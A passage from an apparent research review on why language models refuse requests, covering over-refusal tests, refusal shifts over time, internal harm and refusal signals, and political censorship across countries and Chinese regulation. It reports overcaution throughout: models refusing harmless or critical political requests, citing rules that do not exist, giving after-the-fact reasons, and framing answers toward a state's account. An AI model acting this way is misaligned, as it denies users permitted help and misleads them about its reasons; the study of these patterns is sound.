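The classifiers also departed from Hollywood's standards. Proebsting and colleagues read 50 wrongly flagged texts per service from the second group and found violence in 29 of OpenAI's and 32 of Claude's, often shootings or action scenes in PG-13 stories. Ratings boards have long been lenient toward violence, so a filter that had learned their norms should have let these plots through. OpenAI's 2022 list exempts neutral depictions of violence, so its written rules don't explain the errors well either.

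### Refusals that changed within weeks

Most studies test a model once, which makes it hard to tell a company's rule from a lasting tendency in the model. Dai and colleagues built AI Watchman to repeat the same test every two weeks. They chose 421 social issues, mostly from the research topics of the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, and collected 3,121 Wikipedia articles about them. The system prompts each chatbot to repeat an article and counts explicit refusals. It also sends the articles to OpenAI's moderation classifier.

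In results from summer 2025, GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of the articles and GPT-5 refused 1.2%. The classifier flagged 2.4%. OpenAI had said that GPT-5 would refuse less, but the drop may not reflect that policy. Most of GPT-4.1's refusals cited length, compared with only 5.2% of GPT-5's. Without those refusals, both models refused a little over 1% of the articles. These refusal rates exclude articles that GPT-5 redacted or summarised without openly refusing.

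Changes within a single model are more informative. Between 18 August and 1 September, GPT-4.1's refusals of articles about Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%, while GPT-5's refusals and the classifier's flags for Israel-related articles did not increase. In the week of 2 September, GPT-5's refusals of articles about abortion rose from 0% to 20%, and about a week later GPT-4.1's reached 30%. OpenAI announced no policy change in either case. Dai and colleagues note that Texas was passing a law against mailing abortion pills and that the war in Gaza was in the news, but they can only speculate about a connection.

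These percentages are based on at most ten articles per issue, so the rise for Israel's image means about four more refusals, and the rise for GPT-5 on abortion came from two articles. Chance could have produced some of this, because GPT-4.1 gave inconsistent results for 5.6% of all the articles over the period. Running every article many times would show whether it did, but running all the models just once a week already costs more than $11,000 a year.

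The researchers repeated some of the abortion tests. GPT-4.1 openly refused to repeat the article "Abortion" in 88 of 100 attempts and failed to comply in the other 12 without saying so. It refused "History of abortion" every time and never refused a control article, "Skilled worker". If the model had always behaved like this, the chance of no open refusal for "Abortion" would have been 12% in any one run and less than 0.2% in three runs in a row. A real change is much more likely. No one repeated the tests on Israel, so the evidence for that change is weaker.

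OpenAI could not plausibly have pretrained GPT-4.1 again within two weeks, so a norm absorbed in pretraining cannot by itself explain a sudden rise in refusals. The company must have changed something, though not necessarily a policy. An update meant to prevent dangerous medical instructions could have accidentally made the model refuse a history of abortion. If so, the developer's change caused the refusal, but associations from pretraining may have determined which articles it affected.

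The moderation classifier did not change during the study, and its flags show that a list of refused topics can be misleading. Violence accounted for 81.5% of all its flags. The category it flagged most was articles on subjects that China censors, but many of these articles describe killings or persecution, so the flags may not reflect political caution. It also flagged a passage about the car crash that killed Joe Biden's first wife and daughter.

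### Refusals without a matching rule

Some of the reasons the models gave for refusing do not fit OpenAI's listed categories. GPT-5 declined to repeat the article "Weinstein effect" because its allegations about real people "could be defamatory". It declined "Tech bro" because it could not verify recent claims about real people. Other refusals cited copyright, although Wikipedia's licence lets anyone reproduce its text with attribution. GPT-5 repeated many other articles with recent claims about public figures, so it was not applying a consistent rule against such claims.

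Such refusals are only modest evidence against the developer route, because companies don't publish all their training instructions and a model may apply a rule against false accusations too broadly, even to an encyclopedia. The worry about defamation probably didn't come from American platforms, since Section 230 largely protected them from liability for what their users wrote. AI companies have less certain protection for text their own models write, so they have more reason to be cautious. A model may even cite a rule that nobody wrote, a problem best documented for political criticism.

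Comparing models is more informative, because models that had absorbed the same norms should refuse similar subjects. Dai and colleagues found little overlap. GPT-4.1 most often refused articles about American politicians, GPT-5 articles about politics and government more broadly, and DeepSeek articles on subjects that China censors, at a rate of about 31%. The difference between the two companies favours the explanation from developer rules, including rules that a government imposes. Neither explanation easily accounts for the difference between OpenAI's two models, which had largely the same published policies and probably learned from much of the same text. Details of post-training that never appear in a policy may matter more than absorbed norms or developer rules.

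## Do refusals follow harm or the look of a forbidden topic?

The fourth premise of the inheritance claim is that prohibitions absorbed from the web survive post-training and cause refusals that don't match a judgement of harm. Such refusals are fairly easy to demonstrate, because they occur whenever a model refuses a harmless request that resembles a forbidden one. Showing that the web causes them is much harder, because post-training can produce the same mistake.

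### Topic, rule and consequences

A model that only recognises topics refuses when a request contains words or subjects that often appear in forbidden requests. A model that applies a rule checks whether the request falls under a written prohibition. A model that judges consequences considers what would probably happen if it helped. The table shows how each would treat four hypothetical requests if the developer had forbidden all instructions for using weapons.

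| Request | Recognises the topic | Applies the rule | Judges consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| How do I shoot a wedding in low light? | May refuse | Answers | Answers |
| How do I shoot a deer cleanly in hunting season? | Refuses | Refuses | Answers |
| How do I shoot my neighbour's dog without getting caught? | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| How can I make sure my neighbour's dog never barks again? | Answers | Answers | Asks what the user means, or offers only humane advice |

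Most tests use requests like the ones about the wedding and about shooting the dog. A model can get both right just by understanding the sentence, so a good score doesn't show that it would help the hunter or notice the possible threat in the question about barking.

### XSTest and the first over-refusal results

*XSTEST* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known test of this kind. It contains 250 safe questions that use the vocabulary of dangerous ones, and 200 unsafe questions made by editing the safe ones as little as possible. For example, a question about killing a Python process (stopping a computer program) became one about killing a person. The safe questions come in ten types, including figures of speech, violence in video games, definitions, historical events and the private details of fictional characters.

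They tested three models, two of them with and without a system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation. These are the refusal rates for the safe questions:

| Model | Fully refused | Partly refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, original system prompt | 38% | 21.6% |
| Llama 2 70B, no system prompt | 14% | 15.6% |
| Mistral 7B, no system prompt | 0.8% | 0.8% |
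| Mistral 7B, safety system prompt | 9.6% | 9.2% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2% |

Röttger and colleagues blame refusals of safe questions on "lexical overfitting", meaning that the models were too sensitive to particular words. That fits Llama 2's refusal to say where to buy a can of coke, but it fits other cases less well. With its original system prompt, Llama 2 fully refused 24 of the 25 questions about violence in safe settings such as games and sport, although it usually recognised the setting. Asked how to kill someone in the game Call of Duty, it replied that it could not advise on harming anyone "whether in a video game or in real life". The reply correctly identified the setting as a game, so the refusal looks more like a rule applied too broadly than a misread word.

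Mistral's results are some evidence against the inheritance claim. Its developer deliberately released this version without moderation. The model had learned from web text like the others, and a Mistral 7B base model sometimes refused harmful requests in the tests by Yu and colleagues. Yet after ordinary training to follow instructions, Mistral fully refused only two of the 250 safe questions and complied with even the most unsafe ones. If it had absorbed a habit of refusing, little of it was left. Adding a short safety prompt raised Mistral's full refusals of safe questions to 9.6%, and removing Llama 2's prompt cut that model's from 38% to 14%. In both cases, changing the developer's instructions changed the refusal rate without any change to pretraining.

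However, none of XSTest's ten prompt types covers content such as erotica, which websites restricted heavily even though it does adults little harm. Mistral could still refuse to write such content because it is taboo, and its XSTest score would not change.

### Newer models and the filters around them

Developers have since greatly reduced over-refusal, at least on their own tests. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, refused 0.23% of harmless requests, according to *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card Alignment and Safety*, compared with 0.13% for Opus 4.1 and 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5, both earlier models. Most of the harmless requests Opus 4.5 refused were about chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking.

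In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Opus 5 had among the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with different safeguards, reports that the model rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics. The model also gave undesirable answers to harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, so it may over-refuse less partly because it is more permissive, rather than because it has better judgement.

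Developers can also train a model on the kinds of request that XSTest popularized. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) describes a training set called FakeHarm, with 18 types of harmless request that sound dangerous. Many match XSTest's types, such as words with two meanings, figures of speech and fictional characters' privacy. A model trained this way may learn a list of exceptions and still misjudge a harmless request of a new type. The researchers also dropped any request for which the model never produced a satisfactory answer, which would tend to exclude the hardest cases for it.

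A product can have a high refusal rate even if its model has a low one. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how Anthropic's classifiers screened every prompt to Claude Fable 5 for questions about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and AI engineering. Flagged prompts never reached Fable 5. In Anthropic's own apps, the older Opus 4.8 answered them instead, while programmers using the API got a refusal.

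Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that Anthropic cut the biology blocks by about 85% in August to reduce false alarms but still barred work in areas such as virology and toxicology. Anthropic openly accepts that Fable 5.1's cybersecurity classifiers will block some harmless uses. These blocks are still a response to harm, but the company judges the danger of a whole subject in advance, and the classifier then ignores most of what makes one request safer than another. Refusing by topic therefore doesn't by itself show that a taboo is the cause.

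Biology also provides the widest recent comparison of models. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models 47 protein-design tasks, each in three versions that named different target proteins. In one task, the benign version named a human protein, the borderline version a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium, and the "dual-use" version a bacterial toxin regulated by the US government as a dangerous agent. Given the same prompts, the models had refusal rates ranging from 0.1% to 94.6%. The provider's identity predicted refusals, but its home country did not.

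The researchers then measured how well each model told the versions apart with Youden's J:

J = share of dual-use requests refused − share of benign requests refused

A model scores 0 if it refuses either everything or nothing. xAI's Grok 4.20 had the best score, 0.787, although six models refused more often overall. Claude Opus 4.7 refused no more of the dual-use requests than earlier versions did but scored 65% lower, presumably because it refused more of the harmless ones.

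But even a high J may reflect recognition of a topic. Weidener and colleagues assigned each request to a version by checking official lists of dangerous organisms and toxins, not by assessing what the finished protein could do. Their example of a dual-use request is for a protein that binds tightly to a toxin, which could be a step towards an antidote. The prompt labels the toxin a "select agent", so a model could improve its score by refusing when it sees those words. Among the strict refusals from Anthropic's models, 99.8% fell under a single reason code. The researchers take this as a sign that the refusals came from a few standard templates, possibly added by Anthropic's software around the model, rather than from case-by-case reasoning.

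### How post-training creates surface cues

A small amount of post-training can make a model refuse requests because of the words in them. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Minji Kim and Hyounghun Kim trained four base models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 safety examples. They kept the harmful requests the same and varied only the answers, which gave a stock refusal ("I'm sorry, but I cannot..."), a reason why the request was dangerous, or both. An answer that gives only a reason still provides no help with the request. When asked how to blow up a house, a model trained on reasons alone described the danger and gave no method.

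The table shows how often two of the models then answered XSTest's safe questions. The last column gives the range for both models across two sets of harmful requests.

| Answers used in training | Llama 3.1 8B, safe questions answered | Mistral 7B, safe questions answered | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal and reason | 39% | 49% | 0–2% |
| Stock refusal only | 48% | 56% | 1–5% |
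| Reason only | 71% | 75% | 2–6% |
| Reason that names the requested action | 80% | 83% | 4–8% |

Dropping the stock refusal greatly reduced over-refusal. The models also answered slightly more harmful requests, so the gain was not entirely free.

Kim and Kim suggest this happens because a fixed opening is easy to link to alarming words. They measured which parts of a harmless request most affected the start of Llama's answer. When Llama was trained on stock refusals with reasons, a risky word had the most influence in 61% of the 79 requests they inspected, and a word relevant to the meaning in only 9%. When it was trained on reasons alone, relevant words had the most influence in 99%.

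In another experiment, they added the stock refusal only to answers whose request contained a chosen word. When the word was "shoot", the model answered 72% of harmless requests containing it, down from 88%, while its rates for "drug", "kill" and "steal" hardly changed. They used 50 requests per word, so the drop was only eight requests, but the rate fell for each of the five words they tried when it was the chosen word. Even a friendly fixed opening, "Thank you for asking!", put before every reason, cut the share of safe XSTest questions that Llama answered from 71% to 44%.

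These results weaken one of the tests for a norm absorbed from the web. Such a norm would make refusals depend on a request's apparent topic, but Kim and Kim produced the same pattern with 256 training examples after pretraining. The models may still have learned from the web which words tend to occur together in dangerous requests, though they did not need to learn refusal there. Commercial developers use much more varied training data, so their models may depend less on stock phrases than these did.

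Refusals can also depend on irrelevant information about the user. In *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, Li, Chen and Saphra (2024) sent more than 225,000 requests to GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, after short introductions from invented users. The model refused 76% of requests for conservative arguments from liberal users, but 44% from conservative users. For liberal arguments, it refused 40% of requests from liberal users and 68% from conservative users. An argument for gun control does much the same harm or good whoever asks for it, so the model seems to have been matching its responses to the user's presumed views.

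Their findings on requests for censored or illegal information are less certain. GPT-3.5 refused such requests more often when the user was female, young or Asian-American. But each group had only five introductions, all written by ChatGPT. On these requests, two sets of introductions for the same ethnic group also produced significantly different refusal rates, so some of the apparent bias could come from details in the introductions. GPT-3.5 is also long out of date, so its refusal rates are weak evidence about current assistants.

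### Separate signals for harm and refusal

A model may refuse a harmless request because it misclassifies the request as harmful, or it may classify the request correctly and refuse anyway. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that the second often happens. The study compared a model's internal activity at the end of the user's request with its activity just before the answer begins. At the end of the request, activity depended mainly on whether the request was harmful, so a harmless request that the model was about to refuse produced activity like that of other harmless requests. Just before the answer, activity depended mainly on whether the model was about to refuse, and the same request produced activity like that of other refused requests.

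Zhao and colleagues then tested the two signals separately. After a harmless request, they added a question asking whether it could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". Strengthening the harm signal changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while strengthening the refusal signal generally left it at "No". They conclude that the refusal signal can make a model decline without changing its assessment of harm.

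The second result of this test may be weaker evidence than it seems. In the discussion under the forum post *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a reader pointed out that answering "No" is not the same as declining to answer. The researchers replied that the refusal signal mostly produces the words of a refusal. If so, it would favour "No" whether or not the model's assessment of harm had changed. The change to "Certainly" doesn't have this problem, because a push towards refusing would not produce that word.

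The same post reports that the harm signal varied between categories of risk while the refusal signal was more uniform. A uniform signal could make a model that learns to refuse one subject more likely to refuse others. *HARC* (July 2026) also reported that the two signals can be separated, and introduced a training method that links them, which its developers say improves safety without reducing general ability.

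A model can also refuse less while its internal signal of harm remains intact. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* examines 138 versions of eight chat models after further training on harmless data. In 84 of them, the share of harmful requests that the model fulfilled rose by at least ten percentage points. Cao, Lyu and colleagues fitted a simple detector of harm to each original model and applied it unchanged to the new versions. When applied at the end of the request, the detector worked as well as before in all 138, scoring a harmful request higher than a harmless one at least 99.8% of the time.

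The change appeared just before the answer, where the versions that refused less kept a median of 38% of the original separation between harmful and harmless requests, compared with 87% for the others. The more harmful requests a version fulfilled, the less separation it kept (a rank correlation of −0.87). The models still had the information, but it no longer had the same effect on the answer.

It is less certain that the detector was measuring harm. The harmful requests came from public safety tests and the harmless ones from collections of everyday instructions, so the two groups also differ in subject. A detector of dangerous subjects could score nearly as well. Cao and colleagues found the same contrast on requests from other sources, though the detector was weaker there to begin with, and they caution that it shows what information a model carries, not whether the model uses it. Zhao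 and colleagues come closer to separating harm from topic, because a model that refuses a harmless request is probably responding to something other than harm. Running both detectors on pairs like XSTest's would be a better check, since the two requests in a pair share most of their words.

### Why a stated reason is weak evidence

Asking the model why it refused doesn't resolve these difficulties. Mittal (2026), in *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, asked four models to state their safety rules for 45 categories of request, then compared the rules with their answers to 450 prompts labelled harmful in a public test and 9,000 reworded versions. Under its stated rules, Llama 3.3 would refuse every request in 36 of the categories. Its answers matched its stated rules only about a quarter of the time. The match rate was 29% for DeepSeek-V3.1, 55% for GPT-4.1 and 80% for o4-mini, an OpenAI model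 that reasons before answering. But o4-mini gave no usable description of its rules for 13 categories, often because it refused to discuss them.

The four models' stated policies had the same type of rule in only five categories, which is hard to reconcile with a single set of norms absorbed from the web. But these statements may not accurately reflect what the models absorbed, because a model asked about its policy generates a plausible description and may have no stored rule to look up.

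Some of the mismatches also reflect well on the models. The test counts religious proselytising as harmful, and DeepSeek's stated rule was to always refuse such requests. It then wrote a Facebook post promoting Hinduism, which was more sensible than refusing because the post would do little harm.

Mittal also found that GPT-4.1 refused 67% of the original prompts but only 23% of the reworded ones. The rewording did not make the requests safer, so the drop looks like strong evidence that refusals depend on wording. But the true drop may be a good deal smaller, because the scoring relied on a list of refusal phrases and some of the reworded prompts were in other languages. If the list contained only English phrases, a refusal in Chinese could have counted as compliance.

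The safety concern a model states may also not be why it refused. A model writes its answer one piece at a time, and once it has written "I'm sorry, but I cannot", whatever follows has to fit. One of Kim and Kim's models refused to explain how to blow up a balloon and then recommended safety guidelines for handling balloons. The phrase "blow up" probably triggered the refusal, and the model added the concern for safety afterwards.

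The reasoning a model writes before its answer could influence whether it refuses, but it may still be incomplete. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is among the most capable models it has tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning, which makes that reasoning a less reliable record of why it refused.

### Does reasoning about a policy mean reasoning about harm?

Developers have a good reply to much of this evidence, which is that they no longer train models just to pair dangerous requests with stock refusals. OpenAI's "safe completion" training, in which GPT-5 learned to reason from written policies, scores answers more on what they would let someone do and less on how the request looks. Identical answers to the two pyrotechnics questions that o3 treated so differently should therefore earn about the same safety reward.

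Anthropic has moved in a similar direction. In January 2026 it published a new constitution for Claude, which sets out the values it wants the model to have. The new version replaces a list of separate principles with explanations of why Claude should behave in certain ways, and keeps firm rules for a few especially dangerous cases. Under it, Claude should weigh how likely and how severe a harm is, and how much its help adds to what is freely available. Anthropic says it post-trains its recent models toward the values in the constitution.

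A model can reason about a policy without reasoning about harm, depending on what the policy forbids. A model applying a ban on erotica can reason at length about whether a love scene qualifies without considering who would be hurt. But to apply a ban on answers that make a crime materially easier, it has to think about consequences. The constitution calls for this kind of thinking in most cases, and so do parts of OpenAI's policies.

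Researchers could test what a model has learned by changing the policy and the consequences separately. They could give it a policy that forbids something harmless, such as recipes containing coriander, and see whether it refuses. They could then keep the policy fixed and change only what someone could do with the answer. A model that obeyed the coriander policy would be following a rule rather than judging harm, however thoughtful its reasoning sounded. That might be acceptable in a company's cooking app.

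Studies have measured mixed effects of reasoning on over-refusal. *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card Alignment and Safety* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 refused a larger share of harmless requests when it was allowed to reason at length before answering. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious cybersecurity requests in its coding tool much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones.

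In Mittal's audit, the reasoning model o4-mini refused 76% of XSTest, which has 250 safe questions and 200 unsafe ones that a good model should refuse. Even if o4-mini refused every unsafe question, it must also have refused at least 142 of the safe ones, or 57%. GPT-4.1 refused 41% of the set, less than the 44% that is unsafe, so it may not have refused any safe questions. But Mittal reached the models through Microsoft's Azure service, whose own filter can block a prompt before the model reads it, and counted those blocks as refusals. On OR-Bench, another set of requests that mostly sound worse than they are, o4-mini's refusal rate was 100%, which suggests that something other than the model's reasoning was responsible.

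None of these comparisons isolates reasoning, because the models also differ in their training data, policies and filters. Kim and Kim's experiment is better controlled, but it tested the effect of including reasons in the training answers, not the effect of reasoning before a reply. The constitution can't explain why Claude models so rarely refuse harmless test requests either. Sonnet 4.5 came out in September 2025, four months before Anthropic published the document, and already refused only 0.05% of them. Such tests leave almost no room for improvement, so if the constitution has made Claude better at judging harm, the difference is more likely to appear in requests like the hunter's, where applying a broad rule and considering the likely consequences lead to different answers.

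## Political criticism: the best-measured case

Thailand imprisons people for insulting its king, and Britain does not. A request for a protest flyer against King Vajiralongkorn can be identical to one against King Charles III except for the name. Researchers can therefore vary the legal restriction while keeping the request the same, which is hard to do with love scenes or swearing. Criticising a government also does little direct harm to others, so a model that considered only harm to others would treat the two requests alike.

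A user may go to prison for handing out the flyer in Bangkok, but almost certainly not for handing out its counterpart in London. If a model refuses more often for Thailand, the reason may be a censor's norm it has absorbed, a rule from its developer, or a judgment that the flyer could get the user arrested.

### Ten models, ten jurisdictions

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) compares refusals across ten countries and territories. In March 2026 the Board tested ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. The Board gets its money from a trust that Meta funds, but Meta had no role in the study.

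Five of the jurisdictions actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities: Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey. Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States have no such laws or rarely enforce them. For each jurisdiction the Board chose four targets: a named leader, a public office, an institution or ruling party, and the government as a whole. It made seven requests about each target. Two asked for critical material, a protest flyer and a satirical limerick. Three asked for a yes-or-no opinion, such as whether to support the target. The last two asked for an argument justifying violence against the target and a limerick depicting or endorsing that violence. The Board planned to collect 14,000 responses, with five repetitions, and obtained 13,524.

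The Board sent every request in English from Australia, where such criticism is legal. It also switched off the cloud providers' optional safety filters, so the refusals it recorded came from the models. The Board counted a flyer as a refusal if it praised its target or was neutral about it.

| Request | Refused, permissive jurisdictions | Refused, restrictive jurisdictions |
|---|---|---|
| Critical flyer or limerick | 14% | 34% |
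| Yes-or-no opinion | 41% | 41% |
| Content about violence | 94% | 92% |

After allowing for differences between models, jurisdictions and targets, the Board estimated that the odds of refusing critical material were 8.6 times as high for the restrictive group. The 95% confidence interval is very wide (2.8 to 27), partly because there were only ten jurisdictions.

The models refused nearly all requests for violent content, which left little room for differences between countries. Some models declined most requests for political opinions and others almost none, usually regardless of the country, which suggests that developers had set a general policy. The Board cites Anthropic's stated aim of making Claude politically even-handed.

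The averages for critical material also hide large differences between models:

| Model | Refused, permissive | Refused, restrictive |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |

The Board calls the last model Claude Sonnet 4, but the version it tested was 4.5. That version refused almost no harmless requests in Anthropic's own tests, so those tests can't have included many requests for protest flyers. Claude Opus 4.1 refused more than half of the requests for critical material, even for permissive jurisdictions.

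Refusals to write flyers against named leaders varied by leader. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused all five flyers against each of Xi Jinping, the Saudi crown prince Mohammed bin Salman and Thailand's king, but wrote all five against each of Donald Trump and Charles III. Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick both refused every flyer against Cambodia's king, Norodom Sihamoni, but wrote every flyer against Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, even though Turkey enforces a law against insulting its president.

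Some refusals cited the law. When the Board requested a flyer against Thailand's king, Gemini 3 Pro replied that it could not produce content that "violates lèse-majesté laws", which punish insults to a monarch. Other refusals cited rules that, as far as the Board could tell, did not exist. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused four of the five flyers against Erdoğan, and in one refusal it said it could not target any political figure, "regardless of country", although it wrote flyers against Trump and Charles III.

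Legal restrictions also affected the opinions that models gave. Models were more likely to say that users should support a permissive government, and that there were no good reasons to protest against a restrictive one. The two DeepSeek models and Llama 4 Maverick accounted for most of the difference on protest. All 60 opinions that DeepSeek-V3 gave about Chinese authorities were favourable.

Llama's answers look less like loyalty to these governments, because they never advised a user to support a restrictive government and usually cited human rights. But they also included claims that there were no good reasons to protest against leaders such as Xi and Erdoğan. Across all the models, 57% of the answers that advised against protesting in restrictive countries mentioned "risk" in their explanations, compared with 12% for permissive countries.

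### Chinese developers and Chinese law

In models made in China, such refusals could result from a known rule, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 4 requires generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and forbids content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity and social stability. Under Article 17, any service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment and register its algorithm before release. Article 21 makes violations punishable under existing laws, including those on cybersecurity and data.

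The Cyberspace Administration of China enforces these rules. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) cites the regulator's statement that 238 services registered in 2024, and a report that its auditors focused on models' answers to politically sensitive questions. After a campaign in 2025, the regulator reported that BaiChuan had stopped using questionable data sources and that other companies had improved their blocking of sensitive content. A Chinese developer can therefore comply by filtering training data, post-training the model or adding a moderation classifier, and users often could not tell which it had done.

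Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, drawn from events that China had censored on social media, Wikipedia pages it had blocked, and Human Rights Watch reports. They put the full set to most models in 100 separate conversations. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan's model refused 60% of the questions, DeepSeek's 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The five American models, versions of GPT and Llama, refused 0% to 3%.

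These figures probably understate the restriction. Pan and Xu counted an answer as a refusal only if it was short and contained a phrase such as "I cannot", so they missed long evasions. They scored accuracy separately and found that about 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely wrong, compared with 6–10% for the GPT models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, who won the Nobel Peace Prize while in a Chinese prison, as a Japanese scientist. That answer could be an evasion, but it could also be an error caused by missing training text if censors or developers had removed most of what was written about him.

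The researchers then looked for causes other than government rules. They reasoned that if Chinese training text were responsible, models should refuse more often in Chinese than in English. The models did, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American developers. This suggests that developers' compliance with the rules explains the refusals better than training text does. It doesn't rule out training text, because a model that learned a norm mainly from Chinese writing might still apply it in English.

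The American models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o refused almost none of Pan and Xu's questions, although Waight and colleagues found signs of Chinese state media's influence in GPT models. State-controlled text seems to have influenced what these models said about China without teaching them to refuse.

Pan and Xu also marked 30 of their questions as less sensitive because the Chinese government allows discussion of the subject or promotes its own account. These included questions about Xi Jinping and the novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. The gap between Chinese and American models narrowed considerably on these questions, which is evidence that neither general caution nor weaker technology fully explains it. This result is less helpful for determining whether the refusals come from rules or from training text. Pan and Xu report in their supplement that Chinese models refused most often on democratic movements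 and least often on leaders and policies. Censored training text could also produce this ranking, since China's censors remove writing about protests and its state media publish a great deal about leaders.

ChatGLM provides a rough comparison over time. Its developers released the underlying version before the 2023 rules took effect, and it refused far less than the other three Chinese models. China had been censoring its web for decades by then, so if refusals came from training text alone, we would expect a higher rate. But this is only one model, and Pan and Xu note that its academic origins may also explain its openness.

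Later Chinese models may restrict answers while refusing less often. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models that answer questions about images. It scored refusals separately from "state-aligned framing", in which an answer promotes the Chinese government's account of a subject, for example by calling the detention camps in Xinjiang "vocational training centers". Across four generations of Alibaba's Qwen models, refusals fell while this framing became more common. The generations also differed in size and design, so a change in policy is not the only possible cause.

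Language affected framing more than Pan and Xu's results suggest it affects refusals. Asking in Chinese roughly tripled the odds of state-aligned framing, and the increase was about the same for Chinese and non-Chinese models. This fits the idea that training text mostly influences how models describe China, while developers mostly decide what models refuse. But framing and refusal can't be cleanly separated, because some of these fluent answers avoid the question and so are also refusals.

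### The same request in another place

Pan and Xu compared questions on different subjects, so some of the differences in refusal could come from the subjects. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, kept the subject and wording the same and changed only the cities and the name of the government. In their prompts, an "ordinary citizen" wants help with political activity concerning a policy such as the minimum wage or voter identification. One version is set in Guangzhou and Wuhan, another in Lyon and Marseille, and a third in the invented towns of Riverton and Oakvale.

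The researchers wrote 216 such requests on 18 topics. Half asked for help organising a peaceful, lawful activity, such as a petition, a boycott or a strike. The other half asked for help with research or writing that the user would do alone. Within each half, equal numbers supported and opposed the government. The table shows the share of English requests that each group of four models refused.

| Models | About China | About a foreign country | About an invented place | Organising | Writing alone |
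|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese-developed | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% | 59.7% | 32.6% |
| US-developed | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 15.0% | 0.5% |

All four Chinese-developed models refused requests about China more often than those about foreign countries, by 38 to 79 percentage points. Kimi K2.6, for example, offered an organising plan for a lawful petition in Canada but steered the user towards official channels when the petition was in Chinese cities. The four models' 24% refusal rate for foreign countries comes largely from Doubao, which refused 61% of those requests, while the other three refused 11 to 13%.

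An earlier study, *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025), reports that DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.1 refused politically sensitive prompts with negligible malicious intent, but that the country concerned did not affect the pattern of refusals. Its prompts came from existing censored or controversial content, so prompts about different countries probably differed in other ways too. Liu and colleagues' matched requests are better suited to isolating the effect of place.

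Models were also more likely to refuse requests to organise, even when the user supported the government. Chinese-developed models refused 53.7% of requests to organise in its favour, compared with 23.6% of requests to write in its favour. This resembles the practice of China's own censors, who often left harsh criticism online but removed posts that could bring people together, according to research that Liu and colleagues cite.

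The evidence on organising is less consistent than the evidence on place. Doubao and Qwen3.8 Max refused over 40 percentage points more often when the user wanted to organise, but DeepSeek refused about equally often either way. The models also refused slightly more often when the user wanted to organise something non-political, such as a charity book drive. Organising raised refusals by 19 points more for political activity than for non-political activity, but with only four models this difference could be chance (p = 0.26).

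Chinese-developed models also refused 42% of requests that criticised a government without organising anyone, which is stricter than the censors' practice. When asked to classify the requests instead of fulfilling them, three of the four models correctly identified 95% of the political requests that didn't mobilise anyone. Chinese developers face penalties for allowing too much, so they have the same reason to restrict broadly as web platforms that feared lawsuits.

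When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese, the effect of organising stayed about the same, but the gap between China and foreign countries shrank from 62 points to 18. Part of the reason is that 23% of the Chinese answers, compared with 2% of the English ones, gave only evasive or heavily qualified help, which did not count as refusal. Counting those answers as refusals widens the gap in Chinese to 32 points. That is still smaller than in English, whereas a norm learned from Chinese text should have had at least as strong an effect in Chinese.

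The evidence was much weaker when Liu and colleagues compared Chinese- and US-developed models as groups. They used requests for help with authoritarian abuses, such as rigging elections or planning coups, and non-political requests of similar severity. The gap in refusals between the two groups was 18.4 points wider for the political requests. But when the researchers shuffled the models' countries of origin, they got a difference at least that large 24% of the time. Leaving out GPT-4o and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the most permissive American models, reduced the difference to −0.9 points. Refusing to help plan a coup isn't evidence of censorship anyway, so we can learn little about political criticism from this result.

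The American models' refusals are the most surprising part of the study, because no Chinese regulator oversees their developers. The published rates imply that these models refused 67 of 864 political requests. Of those 67, 66 concerned China and 65 concerned organising. The models therefore refused about 45% of requests to organise something in China but almost none to write about Chinese policy. The study's regression also implies that they refused about two thirds of requests to organise against the Chinese government and a quarter of requests to organise in its favour.

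### Three readings of the evidence

The table below compares the three possible explanations with the main findings.

| Finding | Absorbed norm | Developer rule | Concern for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese-developed models refuse far more about China | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Developer matters more than prompt language | No | Yes | No |
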